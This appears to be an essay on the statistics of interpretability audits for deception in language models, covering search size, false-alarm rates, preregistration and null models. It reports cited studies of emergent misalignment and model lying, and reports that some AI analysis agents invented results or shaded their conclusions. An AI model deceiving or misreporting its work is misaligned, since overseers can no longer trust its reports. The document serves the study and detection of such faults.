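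### When the auditor already has a deceptive act

Sometimes auditors start from a documented act, such as a lie, and look for the part of the model that caused it. This resembles Donnelly and Friedman's piggy bank example, in which one coin is certainly biased. Something in the model produced the lie, so ruling out one possible mechanism makes the remaining ones more probable.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a search of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields. One version, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers compared the average activation of 2.1 million features before and after this training and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the original model with each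 of these and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models also suppressed the behaviour.

This is good evidence that the ten features can control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the discarded features don't contribute to it, because the team dropped more than 99.9% of them based on their change in activation alone, without steering them. The search would have missed a feature that contributes to the behaviour but fires no more than before.

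The arithmetic shows how much such exclusions are worth. Assume that a single mechanism produced the act, that every searched item is equally likely to be it, and that the search flags exactly one. When α is small and m is large, the odds that the flagged feature is the mechanism, against every alternative, are approximately

posterior odds = cs/(mα) × 1/(1 − cs)

The auditor would get cs/(mα) by testing that feature alone. The factor 1/(1 − cs) comes from the features that the search did not flag. If the dictionary is certain to contain the mechanism and the search never misses it, c and s are both 1 and the odds are infinite, as they are for a DNA database that contains everyone.

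Suppose a dictionary of 32,768 features certainly contains the mechanism, and the test has a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a sensitivity of 0.5. Testing only the flagged feature would give odds of about 15 to 1, or 94%, that it is the mechanism. Clearing the others doubles the odds to about 31 to 1, or 97%. Balding and Donnelly point out that false exclusions, where a test clears the true source, weaken the evidence from clearing other people. Clearing them still helps as long as the test is less likely to clear the true source than an innocent person.

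A sensitivity of 0.5 may be too high. In the lying game that DeLeeuw and colleagues studied, most features with deception labels did not activate during most of the lies. If s were 0.1 and there were only a 20% chance that the dictionary contained the mechanism, the probability would fall from 97% to 38%, and the inactive features would add almost no evidence.

Even when an intervention on a feature changes what the model does, the feature may not be specific to that act. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons (individual units of the network) to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital-city questions,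 the answers barely changed. Those values were nearly constant across questions, and he found no evidence that the neurons carried information specific to Paris or Stockholm. An auditor who only zeroed the neurons might have identified them as the cause of almost any answer.

How researchers choose a feature also affects whether its label counts as evidence. Wang and colleagues interpreted their ten features after steering had selected them, so finding that one represented a "toxic persona" was informative. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with the 200 features in each domain whose activation rose most, then picks some by hand, favouring descriptions that involve manipulation, harmful content or a mocking tone. That is a sensible way to find candidates for steering, but the sinister labels in the final set can't count as further evidence, because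 the researchers selected for them.

### When no act is known

Many audits start with no documented act, only a model that might have a fault. Some hospital investigations start with a similar problem. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society's forensic statistics section, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out that in most murder cases everyone agrees there was a homicide. When a nurse is suspected because many patients died on her shifts, investigators also have to ask whether anyone was killed.

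Jane Bolding, an American nurse, went on trial after being on duty for 57 cardiac arrests. No other nurse had been on duty for more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. No witness had seen her inject anyone with the alleged poison, and doctors could not determine whether it had caused the deaths. The judge acquitted her. The tiny probability of coincidence didn't establish that there had been a crime, and proven murders by medical staff are extremely rare.

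For a model, "nothing is wrong" is likewise a live hypothesis. Let π be the probability before the search that the model has the fault. If it does, its mechanism is among the m items with probability c, and the auditor has no reason to favour any one of them. The prior probability that a particular feature is the mechanism is πc/m, so the prior odds of that hypothesis against no fault are

πc / (m(1 − π))

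Now suppose the search flags this feature and nothing else. It does so with probability s if the feature is the mechanism, and with probability α if the model is clean. The other m − 1 features must stay quiet under both hypotheses. If features fire independently, the probability of that is the same in both cases and cancels out. The likelihood ratio is therefore s/α, and

posterior odds = [πc/(1 − π)] × [s/(mα)]

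Suppose π is 0.01 and the search is the same as before, with c = 1, s = 0.5, m = 32,768 and α = one in a million. The likelihood ratio for the feature is 500,000, but its prior odds are only 1 to about 3.2 million, so the posterior odds are about 0.154, a probability of about 13%. The probability was 97% for the same search result when the auditor knew that some mechanism had to be responsible.

An auditor can divide either the prior odds or the likelihood ratio by m. One who follows Stockmarr and considers the dictionary as a whole starts with prior odds of 1 to 99 that the mechanism is somewhere in it. Dividing the likelihood ratio of 500,000 by m gives 15.3, so the posterior odds are again 0.154. It is an error to divide both by m, which gives a probability of about 1 in 210,000, or neither, which gives 99.98%.

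These figures leave out the possibility that the model has the fault but the search missed the mechanism and the hit is a coincidence. Including it raises the total probability of a fault to only about 14%.

If 100,000 models were audited, 1,000 would have the fault, and the search would flag the mechanism in 500 of them. It would also flag something in about 3,200 of the 99,000 clean models. A clean model has only about a 3% chance of producing a hit, but most hits come from clean models because there are so many more of them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* describes the general pattern, in which flags can become unreliable well before false alarms become likely if the search is expected to find less than one true target.

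Searching every feature does not fix this. The example already assumes that the dictionary contains the mechanism if there is one. If the sensitivity were also 1, the probability would rise only to 24%. A DNA search of the whole population would identify the source, but a search of every feature cannot rule out the possibility that the model has no fault, because that possibility isn't an entry in the dictionary.

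The next table gives the probability that the flagged feature is the mechanism for different priors and false-alarm rates, with c, s and m unchanged. It again leaves out faults that the search missed.

| Prior probability of a fault (π) | α = 1 in 10,000 | α = 1 in a million | α = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13% | 94% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 63% | 99.4% |

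With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a single hit is mild evidence that the model is clean. A clean model would produce 3.3 hits on average and a faulty one 3.8, so finding only one lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.7%.

The prior π depends heavily on what the auditor means by a fault. Every model in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game lied at least once, so π should be high for lying to win a game, but it may be far lower for misleading users without any such incentive. An auditor who uses the high prior for the second, more serious fault will overstate how likely it is.

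### Features named before the search

In the worked example, each feature gets an equal share of the prior because the auditor has no reason to favor any of them. An auditor with a reason to favor one feature can give it a larger share. Suppose earlier experiments on a closely related model suggest a 20% chance that a particular secrecy feature would be the mechanism if the new model were deceptive. Its prior probability is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, which is more than 6,000 times its equal share. If the search flags it, the same likelihood ratio of 500,000 raises its probability to about 99.9%.

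The reason for choosing a suspect matters more than naming him in advance. If the police had picked Puckett at random and tested only him, the match would have been no stronger as evidence than it was after the full search. Similarly, registering a feature in advance gives it no extra weight if the auditor picked it at random.

Writing down a feature's name before the search is still useful because it keeps the result from influencing the prior. Once a search has flagged a feature, it is easy to think of reasons why it was always suspicious, and a dated list shows that the reasons came before the search.

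An auditor can also use labels to narrow the search. Suppose 20 features have labels that suggest deception and, if the model has the fault, there is a 10% chance that one of them is the mechanism. Searching only those 20 reduces c from 1 to 0.1, but it reduces m by a much larger factor. With the other numbers unchanged, a single hit now raises the probability to 96%, compared with 13% for the full dictionary. But finding nothing is hardly reassuring, because a real mechanism would probably be outside the list.

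Even 10% may be too much to give to labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran 149 insider-trading prompts through two Llama models and looked for features that separated responses that made the trade from refusals. In the smaller model, the most discriminating features had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions". These features may reflect only that one group of responses placed trades, rather than any mechanism of deception. But they do show that features which distinguish bad conduct from good can have ordinary labels, which a search for sinister words would miss.

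### Where the analogy fails

Auditors have no equivalent of population genetics for estimating the false-alarm rate, α, when searching a model. Donnelly and Friedman explain that, for DNA, scientists use population samples to estimate how common each variant is, then multiply these frequencies across sites they have reason to treat as independent. An auditor has to measure α for the particular search, and the result depends on what counts as harmless behaviour. In the worked example, if α were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the probability would fall from 13% to 1.5%.

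The prosecution of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, shows how wrong an assumed rate can be. An expert for the court calculated that the chance of a nurse experiencing as many incidents as she had was one in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, used the same data but let the rate of incidents vary between nurses, and got about one in 49. The rate of false hits also varies between features. A feature that responds to talk of fraud will fire far more often in harmless conversations than one that responds to a rare phrase, whereas the DNA match probability is roughly the same for every unrelated person in a database. A single average α hides this variation, and most false hits will come from the features with the highest rates.

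Features are also correlated. A story about a con artist may activate features for lying, betrayal, fraud and secrecy together, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent pieces of evidence. For a rough sense of scale, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* estimates that a year of daily observations that stay correlated for about 30 days is equivalent to only about six independent ones. Correlation can also weaken the evidence from a single flagged feature. The derivation above assumed that the inactive features provide no information about the flagged one, but if features for lying and secrecy normally fire together during a deception, the absence of one should lower confidence in the other.

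Several features may be responsible for the same misbehaviour, whereas the DNA calculations assume a single source, which is why clearing one person increases suspicion of the rest. Wang and colleagues ended with ten features that could each control the misbehaviour. In their secret-key experiment, Lim and colleagues recorded 112 features that had each flipped an answer.

Different components may even do the same job. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the model has to get from the film to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. When he copied activations from a question whose answer was Simba into 12 neurons, the answer usually switched from Scar to Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone, judging by the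 model's scores for the two answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also found that multiple circuits could reproduce one behaviour, in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. An auditor who disables one feature and sees no change may therefore be wrong to clear it, because another feature may have taken over its job.

A solitary hit is also weaker evidence when a fault involves several features. If a fault involved ten features and the search had an independent 50% chance of flagging each, it should find about five. In the worked example, if the search returned only one hit, the probability that it was one of the ten would be just 0.3%, compared with 13% if the fault involved a single feature.

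Finally, a match in a model is a matter of degree. A feature can fire weakly or strongly, on one token or on hundreds, and steering with it can change one answer in a hundred or nearly all of them. DNA testing once had a milder version of this problem. Donnelly and Friedman note that older methods measured fragment lengths only approximately, so laboratories declared a match whenever two lengths were within a set tolerance of each other.

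Small changes to the definition of a match can enormously change the probability of finding one by chance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* considers a person with 1,000 recorded attributes, each with a 0.5% chance of looking suspicious. The chance that 15 attributes named in advance all look suspicious is about 1 in 10³⁵, but the chance that at least 15 of the 1,000 do is about 1 in 4,400. An auditor who reports that a feature fired in 15 suspicious passages has to say whether any 15 would have counted as a match.

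Auditors don't have to reduce every result to a hit or a miss. In the searches for relatives that *Forensic Identification* analyses, everyone in the database has their own likelihood ratio. Write rᵢ for the ratio of feature i, πᵢ for its prior probability of being the mechanism, and π₀ for the probability that no feature in the dictionary is. Then

P(feature i is the mechanism) = πᵢrᵢ / (π₀ + π₁r₁ + … + πₘrₘ)

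In the worked example, the flagged feature has a ratio of 500,000 and every other feature has a ratio of about 0.5, and the formula again gives 13%. The formula also works for a feature that fired a little more strongly than usual and has a ratio of 40. To estimate these ratios, the auditor needs to know how strongly features fire in models with and without the fault, and confirmed faulty models are much harder to find.

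## Recording everything that was searched

Every formula for the strength of a hit contains the search size, m. So far m has been the number of features in one dictionary, but an auditor usually makes several other choices, and each can create more chances of a hit. Nobody else can work out m unless the auditor has kept a record.

### Counting the chances of a hit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot hides information from users. They choose 50 concepts, such as lying and secrecy, find a feature for each concept in 4 layers of the model, and compare each feature's strength with 3 thresholds. The search size is

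m = 50 features × 4 layers × 3 thresholds = 600

A second set of transcripts would double this to 1,200, and a second feature dictionary for each layer would double it again. Abandoned attempts also count, because the auditor would have reported them if they had succeeded. Labels count too, so an auditor who looks for "deception", finds no active features and then tries "manipulation" has enlarged the search.

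Token positions are easy to overlook. Even a rarely active feature, such as the dishonesty feature on Neuronpedia, has another chance to fire at every token of an answer.

The 600 checks overlap, however. A feature that passes the strictest threshold also passes the two looser ones, so the stricter thresholds don't create any new ways for a harmless feature to be flagged. Features for the same concept in different layers also tend to fire together. The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent checks that would give the same chance of at least one false hit. If 1 harmless feature in 1,000 passes the loosest threshold, the possibilities include:

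| Assumption | Effective number | Chance of at least one false hit |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 checks are independent and as loose as the loosest threshold | 600 | 45% |
| Thresholds overlap, but the 200 features are independent | 200 | 18% |
| Thresholds overlap, and each concept's four features always fire together | 50 | 5% |

The true figure is probably between 50 and 200, or lower if features for related concepts, such as lying and secrecy, also fire together. An auditor can estimate the figure by running the whole search on harmless models.

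The last two rows both average 0.2 false hits, but in the last row the false hits come in groups of four. A secrecy feature that fires in all four layers may therefore be only one finding.

The saving on thresholds also applies only if the auditor chooses them beforehand. Some feature always fires most strongly, so an auditor can always get exactly one hit by raising the threshold until only that feature passes.

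### Undisclosed choices

Much of the modern concern about such choices comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called them researcher degrees of freedom and simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect. They used the conventional standard, under which a single test gives a false positive 5% of the time. A researcher who measured two related outcomes and could test either one or their average got a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 61% if the researcher could also collect more data after a non-significant result, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. Those options allow up to 72 combinations, but the combinations overlap, so the chance of a false positive is about the same as with 18 independent tests.

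They also ran a real experiment and found that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. In their first write-up, which met the reporting standards of the time, they reported 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. In the full account, they included 34 students, a third song and ten other questions, and disclosed that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

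An analyst who runs only one test can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe researchers who look at their data, choose a sensible test and run it once, but would have chosen a different test if the data had been different. They cite two papers on how the menstrual cycle affects women's behaviour, published in the same journal in the same year, that used different rules for excluding participants and compared different days of the cycle. Each paper found a significant result. Gelman and Loken regret having called this "fishing", because researchers who know they ran only one test then assume the criticism doesn't apply to them.

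An auditor might read a transcript, notice a secrecy feature firing as the model declines a question, and report it. If a flattery feature had fired during a compliment instead, the auditor might have reported that. The search size should include both possibilities, even though the auditor checked only one.

It is hard to count the checks that someone would have made in other circumstances. Simmons and colleagues rejected simply applying a stricter significance level, partly because it is unclear how many choices contributed to a given finding. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by writing down in advance what would count as a hit, because that list then defines the search.

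### Do circuits survive a change of method?

Automated methods find a circuit by estimating which connections in a model matter for a behaviour and discarding the rest. The analyst has to decide what signal should replace a discarded connection, how to measure the damage to the behaviour and how much damage to accept. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much the explanation depends on these decisions. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would find an incompatible one.

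Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and a standard task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, replacement signal, performance measure and prompt wording, took every option from published software, and registered the plan before the main run. After one discovery method crashed, 15,840 combinations remained, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly occupied and how large it was.

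Two analyses picked at random produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. The choice of performance measure had the most influence, but making every analyst use the same one only reduced the disagreement to 59%.

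Much of the disagreement was about size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at which layers they occupied, the statements differed 27% of the time. This was still above the 20% limit set in advance, but below the 38% for random circuits of matching sizes.

Two circuits can look different and still do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by keeping the discovery method fixed and changing the input. They gave five Pythia models, small open models built for research, a copying task in which the model should predict D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest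 model, two circuits from the same band shared 39% of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 37%. Someone comparing diagrams of these circuits could easily conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

To check what the differing connections did, the team then started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that the method had selected for only one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the additions came from. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits with different connections also worked across bands.

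To make sure their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained tiny models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. In the GPT-2 study, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. The argument is fair, but the sample weakens it. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections and were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Disagreement among circuits that don't work is little evidence of whether working circuits share a mechanism.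 The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so there were few errors to compare.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, but this is also weak evidence. Two circuits that were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated errors would agree on 82% of examples. The paper's case depends much more on the tests across bands.

The discovery methods probably explain part of the conflict. Mahale used fast, approximate methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a slower method that removes connections one at a time and checks the output. When they tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit sizes, it recovered 2–15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, while the slower method recovered 79–99%. Mahale's grid therefore probably includes many circuits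 that a careful analyst would reject for poor performance. The studies also used different tasks and model families, and neither tested a large model.

Mahale's results are good evidence that a claim such as "the deception circuit is in the late layers" can depend heavily on the settings, but weaker evidence that the model has no stable mechanism. If a second analyst finds a different circuit, the first may still be sound, and several different-looking circuits may be versions of one finding. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the discovery at least three times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit under the other conditions. An auditor who does this should record the individual runs as well as the combined circuit.

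### Searches run by AI agents

AI agents can already search a model's features without supervision, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well they do it. For example, some leading agents wrote contrasting texts to separate a feature for Portuguese from related features for Spanish, but as a group they lagged at causal validation (showing that a feature affects what the model does). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that such systems' output can vary substantially from run to run. Repeating a run until it produces something interesting therefore also enlarges the search.

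These searches are cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse social and medical data for about 1.6 cents per analysis. At that price, 3,000 analyses would cost $48. If 1 analysis in 1,000 gives a striking result by chance, and the analyses are independent, an agent that runs 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An agent that stops at its first striking result may leave a misleadingly short record. Suppose it checks the 32,768 features from the earlier example in random order, with the same 1% prior and false-alarm rate of one in a million, and gets its first hit on the 400th. The mechanism was no more likely to be among those 400 features than among any other 400, so the hit still has only about a 13% chance of being the mechanism. Using 400 as the search size in the formula would give 93%, because it would assume that the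 mechanism, if it exists, is among those 400. The order of the search also matters, because if the agent had started with the most plausible features, the early ones would have a larger share of the prior.

Stopping rules also matter when an auditor keeps adding data about one feature. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who started with 10 observations in each of two groups, tested again after adding one more observation to each group, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. The false-positive rate was 22% instead of 5%. An auditor who adds transcripts until a feature looks suspicious raises the false-alarm rate in the same way, so a rate measured on a fixed number of transcripts no longer applies.

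Miao and colleagues gave each agent a belief about a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided which models to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose which one to report. On the immigration question, they reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

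Reading the final reports did not expose the problem. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The complete logs were much more useful. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question and compared them with the results of earlier human researchers. They found that 13.5% of the human results were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the pool. An auditor could report what share of reasonable analyses make a model look as bad as the chosen analysis does, although the answer will depend partly on which agents and prompts generated the pool.

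Telling analysts to look for support for a hypothesis can affect their conclusions more than their beliefs about it do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when they encouraged agents to search for confirmation than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Calling it plausible had only a modest effect.

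Accepting more than one result as a success also widens the search. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling two coding agents to favour confirming results hardly changed their estimates, but it reversed one agent's usual verdict. The other agent more often counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant, in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1. Similarly, an auditor who counts either the secrecy feature or the deception feature as a hit has doubled the number of candidates without loosening any threshold.

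### What the log must hold

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that typical research agents keep no record of the comparisons they discard. For the search with 50 concepts, a usable log would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | All 200 features, with their layers, dictionaries, labels and thresholds | Gives the search size |
| Order | The time and result of every check, including failed and abandoned ones | Shows whether the hit was an early favourite or a last resort |
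| Stopping rule | "Check every feature on 500 transcripts, then stop" | Shows how many chances the false-alarm rate has to cover |
| Criteria fixed in advance | "A hit is a feature above the middle threshold in at least 5 transcripts" | Prevents the auditor from redefining a hit after seeing the results |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adds the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses, and the history of pilot tests. Small changes to such details can reverse a conclusion. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Publishing the final code would let others repeat one version, but not learn how many versions came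 before it.

The log should also include the agents' complete transcripts, with their code and its output. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents had confidently reported invented results.

People often object that exploratory work cannot be preregistered, because nobody can list in advance what they do not yet know to look for. Gelman and Loken partly agree, writing that preregistration "hardly seems possible" for most of their own projects because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. The same is true of many audits, and an auditor who ignored an alarming feature because it was not on a list would be doing a poor job.

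An auditor can record a search without predicting its results. They can explore freely while software logs every check, report any hit as exploratory, and then set the criteria for a new test on fresh evidence. Simmons and colleagues make a similar proposal for psychology. If the next step depends on what the auditor finds, they can set rules for choosing it in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of committing to use harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

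Interpretability researchers have shown that this is practical. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) began with a pilot on 40 neurons. Before extending it to 400, the researchers wrote down the test and the wording for three possible outcomes, and they later listed the analyses they had not registered. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) studied the geometry of features in Google's Gemma. Its researchers fixed the whole analysis before anyone inspected the measurements and ruled out extending the study in response to the results. They found the opposite of what they had predicted.

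An auditor could still explore in secret and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's requirement to disclose pilot tests makes this riskier but does not prevent it. An automatic log that the auditor cannot edit is better protection, though it covers only searches run through the software that keeps the log.

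## Measuring how often a harmless model is flagged

A complete log gives the search size, m, but the strength of a hit also depends on the false-alarm rate, α. Population genetics can predict how often DNA matches occur, but no similar theory predicts α. An auditor therefore has to measure it by running the same search on a null model, one without the fault, and counting the hits.

A famous null model in brain research is a dead salmon, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then divided the scan into small blocks called voxels and checked each one for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold that noise should pass once in 1,000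 tries, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. No voxels passed after either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels on average. The analysis also blurs neighbouring voxels, so false hits come in clumps and a single scan can easily produce twice the average. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of 260 brain-scan studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no correction. They also warned that correction doesn't fix other errors, such as choosing voxels because an effect looks large there and then using the same data to measure the effect.

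### What each null model can test

Nobody doubts that a dead salmon lacks emotions. Auditors have no null model that good, and each of the available ones misses something.

| Null model | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Whether the method finds concepts where there was no training | Anything that an honest trained model also contains |
| Shuffled labels | Whether a feature separates lies from honest answers better than chance | Other differences between the two groups, such as topic |
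| An earlier checkpoint | Whether later training added or strengthened the feature | Faults that were already present |
| Comparable models believed harmless | Whether the feature is unusual for a model of this kind | Faults that the models share |
| Ordinary transcripts from the same model | How often the feature fires in everyday use | Faults that are active in everyday use |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a general test for such comparisons. The auditor calculates a score for the real model, such as how well its best feature separates lies from honest answers, and then calculates the same score for B null versions. If k of them score at least as high as the real model,

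p-value = (1 + k)/(1 + B)

This is the probability that the real model would rank so high if it were another null version. The auditor has to repeat the whole search on every null version and compare the real model's best hit with the best hit from each. The null scores then reflect both the size of the search and any correlations between features.

Shuffling labels takes little compute because it needs no new models. Suppose 100 transcripts contain lies and 100 do not. The auditor assigns the labels at random, finds the feature that best separates the two made-up groups, and does this 999 times. If the best feature for the real labels separates the groups better than the best feature in every shuffle, the p-value is 0.001. This shows that the groups differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with deception. For example, the financial-transactions feature from DeLeeuw and colleagues'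 insider-trading experiment could easily pass this test.

An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before some stage of training. It is useful when the auditor suspects that this stage introduced the fault, as when Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. Ordinary training also changes many features, so a fairer comparison is a copy that received the same amount of training on harmless data. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart are nearly the same model, so testing 20 of them gives much less information than testing 20 separate models.

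### Random networks that seem to contain concepts

The demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then searched every layer for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some directions passed the conventional 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success. The network had learned nothing, but even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can distinguish "wonderful" from "awful".

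The paper calls this the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. In the harder cases, an effect is much larger than guessing would produce but no larger than a random network produces. To find these, the researchers trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 random versions, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

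The other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so predicting it better than chance is weak evidence of what the model has learned. A third experiment, which gave a clearer positive result, used Pythia-160M to predict the locations of named places and compared it with versions that kept its trained word vectors but had random later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers.

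The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The first is estimation error, where the result depends on chance, the sample or the settings, as with uncorrected multiple comparisons. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example because no single feature matches the mechanism. The third is non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as claiming that the model computes a concept because a probe can read it.

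Correction helps only with part of the first problem, and null models help with much of the fourth. The paper describes the third problem as the deepest and gives a small example. Two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Disabling either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so an analyst could report either component as the complete circuit. More of the same data would not resolve the ambiguity, but a different intervention would. If the analyst forces the first component on while the input is off, the output turns on, which could not happen if the second component were the complete circuit.

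The argument for testing against random networks is convincing, but passing such a test is only a minimal requirement for an audit, as the paper says of null tests in general. A deception feature in an honest, well-trained model should also outperform one found in a random network, because the honest model has learned what deception is. Testing against random weights can therefore expose a method that finds concepts everywhere, but it cannot give the false-alarm rate of a search meant to tell deceptive models from honest ones.

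### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Feature dictionaries have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version, the same model before training, and two versions with newly randomised weights. As a further control, they replaced every word vector in the trained model with fresh noise, so that a word had no consistent representation.

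A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features sampled from each dictionary. It was then given passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the feature fired on those words. Labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and both scored far better than the noise control. This pattern held across model sizes. The quality of the reconstructed activations was also broadly similar between random and trained models.

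The trained and untrained models had quite different features. One feature from an untrained model fired on the word "trainers" regardless of meaning, whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate labels. In untrained models, most features responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not enough to show that a dictionary has found complex learned features, but they do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models.

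Researchers who use these dictionaries mostly accepted the experiment but disputed its significance. One reply in a GreaterWrong discussion points out that single-word features are the easiest to label, which would explain the similar scores. It also quotes an earlier control from Anthropic, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many features for single words, such as "file" and "nature". The remaining features fired on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts, and they could not make sense of these features.

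The reply is right that the scoring method explains much of the result, but that is still a problem for an auditor who relies on labels. A feature that fires only on the word "lie" could exist in an untrained network, and a language model could easily label it "references to dishonesty". The auditor should check whether the feature also fires on text that describes deception without using that word.

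The layer a feature comes from also affects the comparison with a random network. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features in five models and found that single-word features were concentrated in the first layer. A random network therefore resembles the first layer of a trained model more than the later layers where abstract concepts usually appear. A feature from a middle layer can easily stand out from this null model without being unusual for a trained model.

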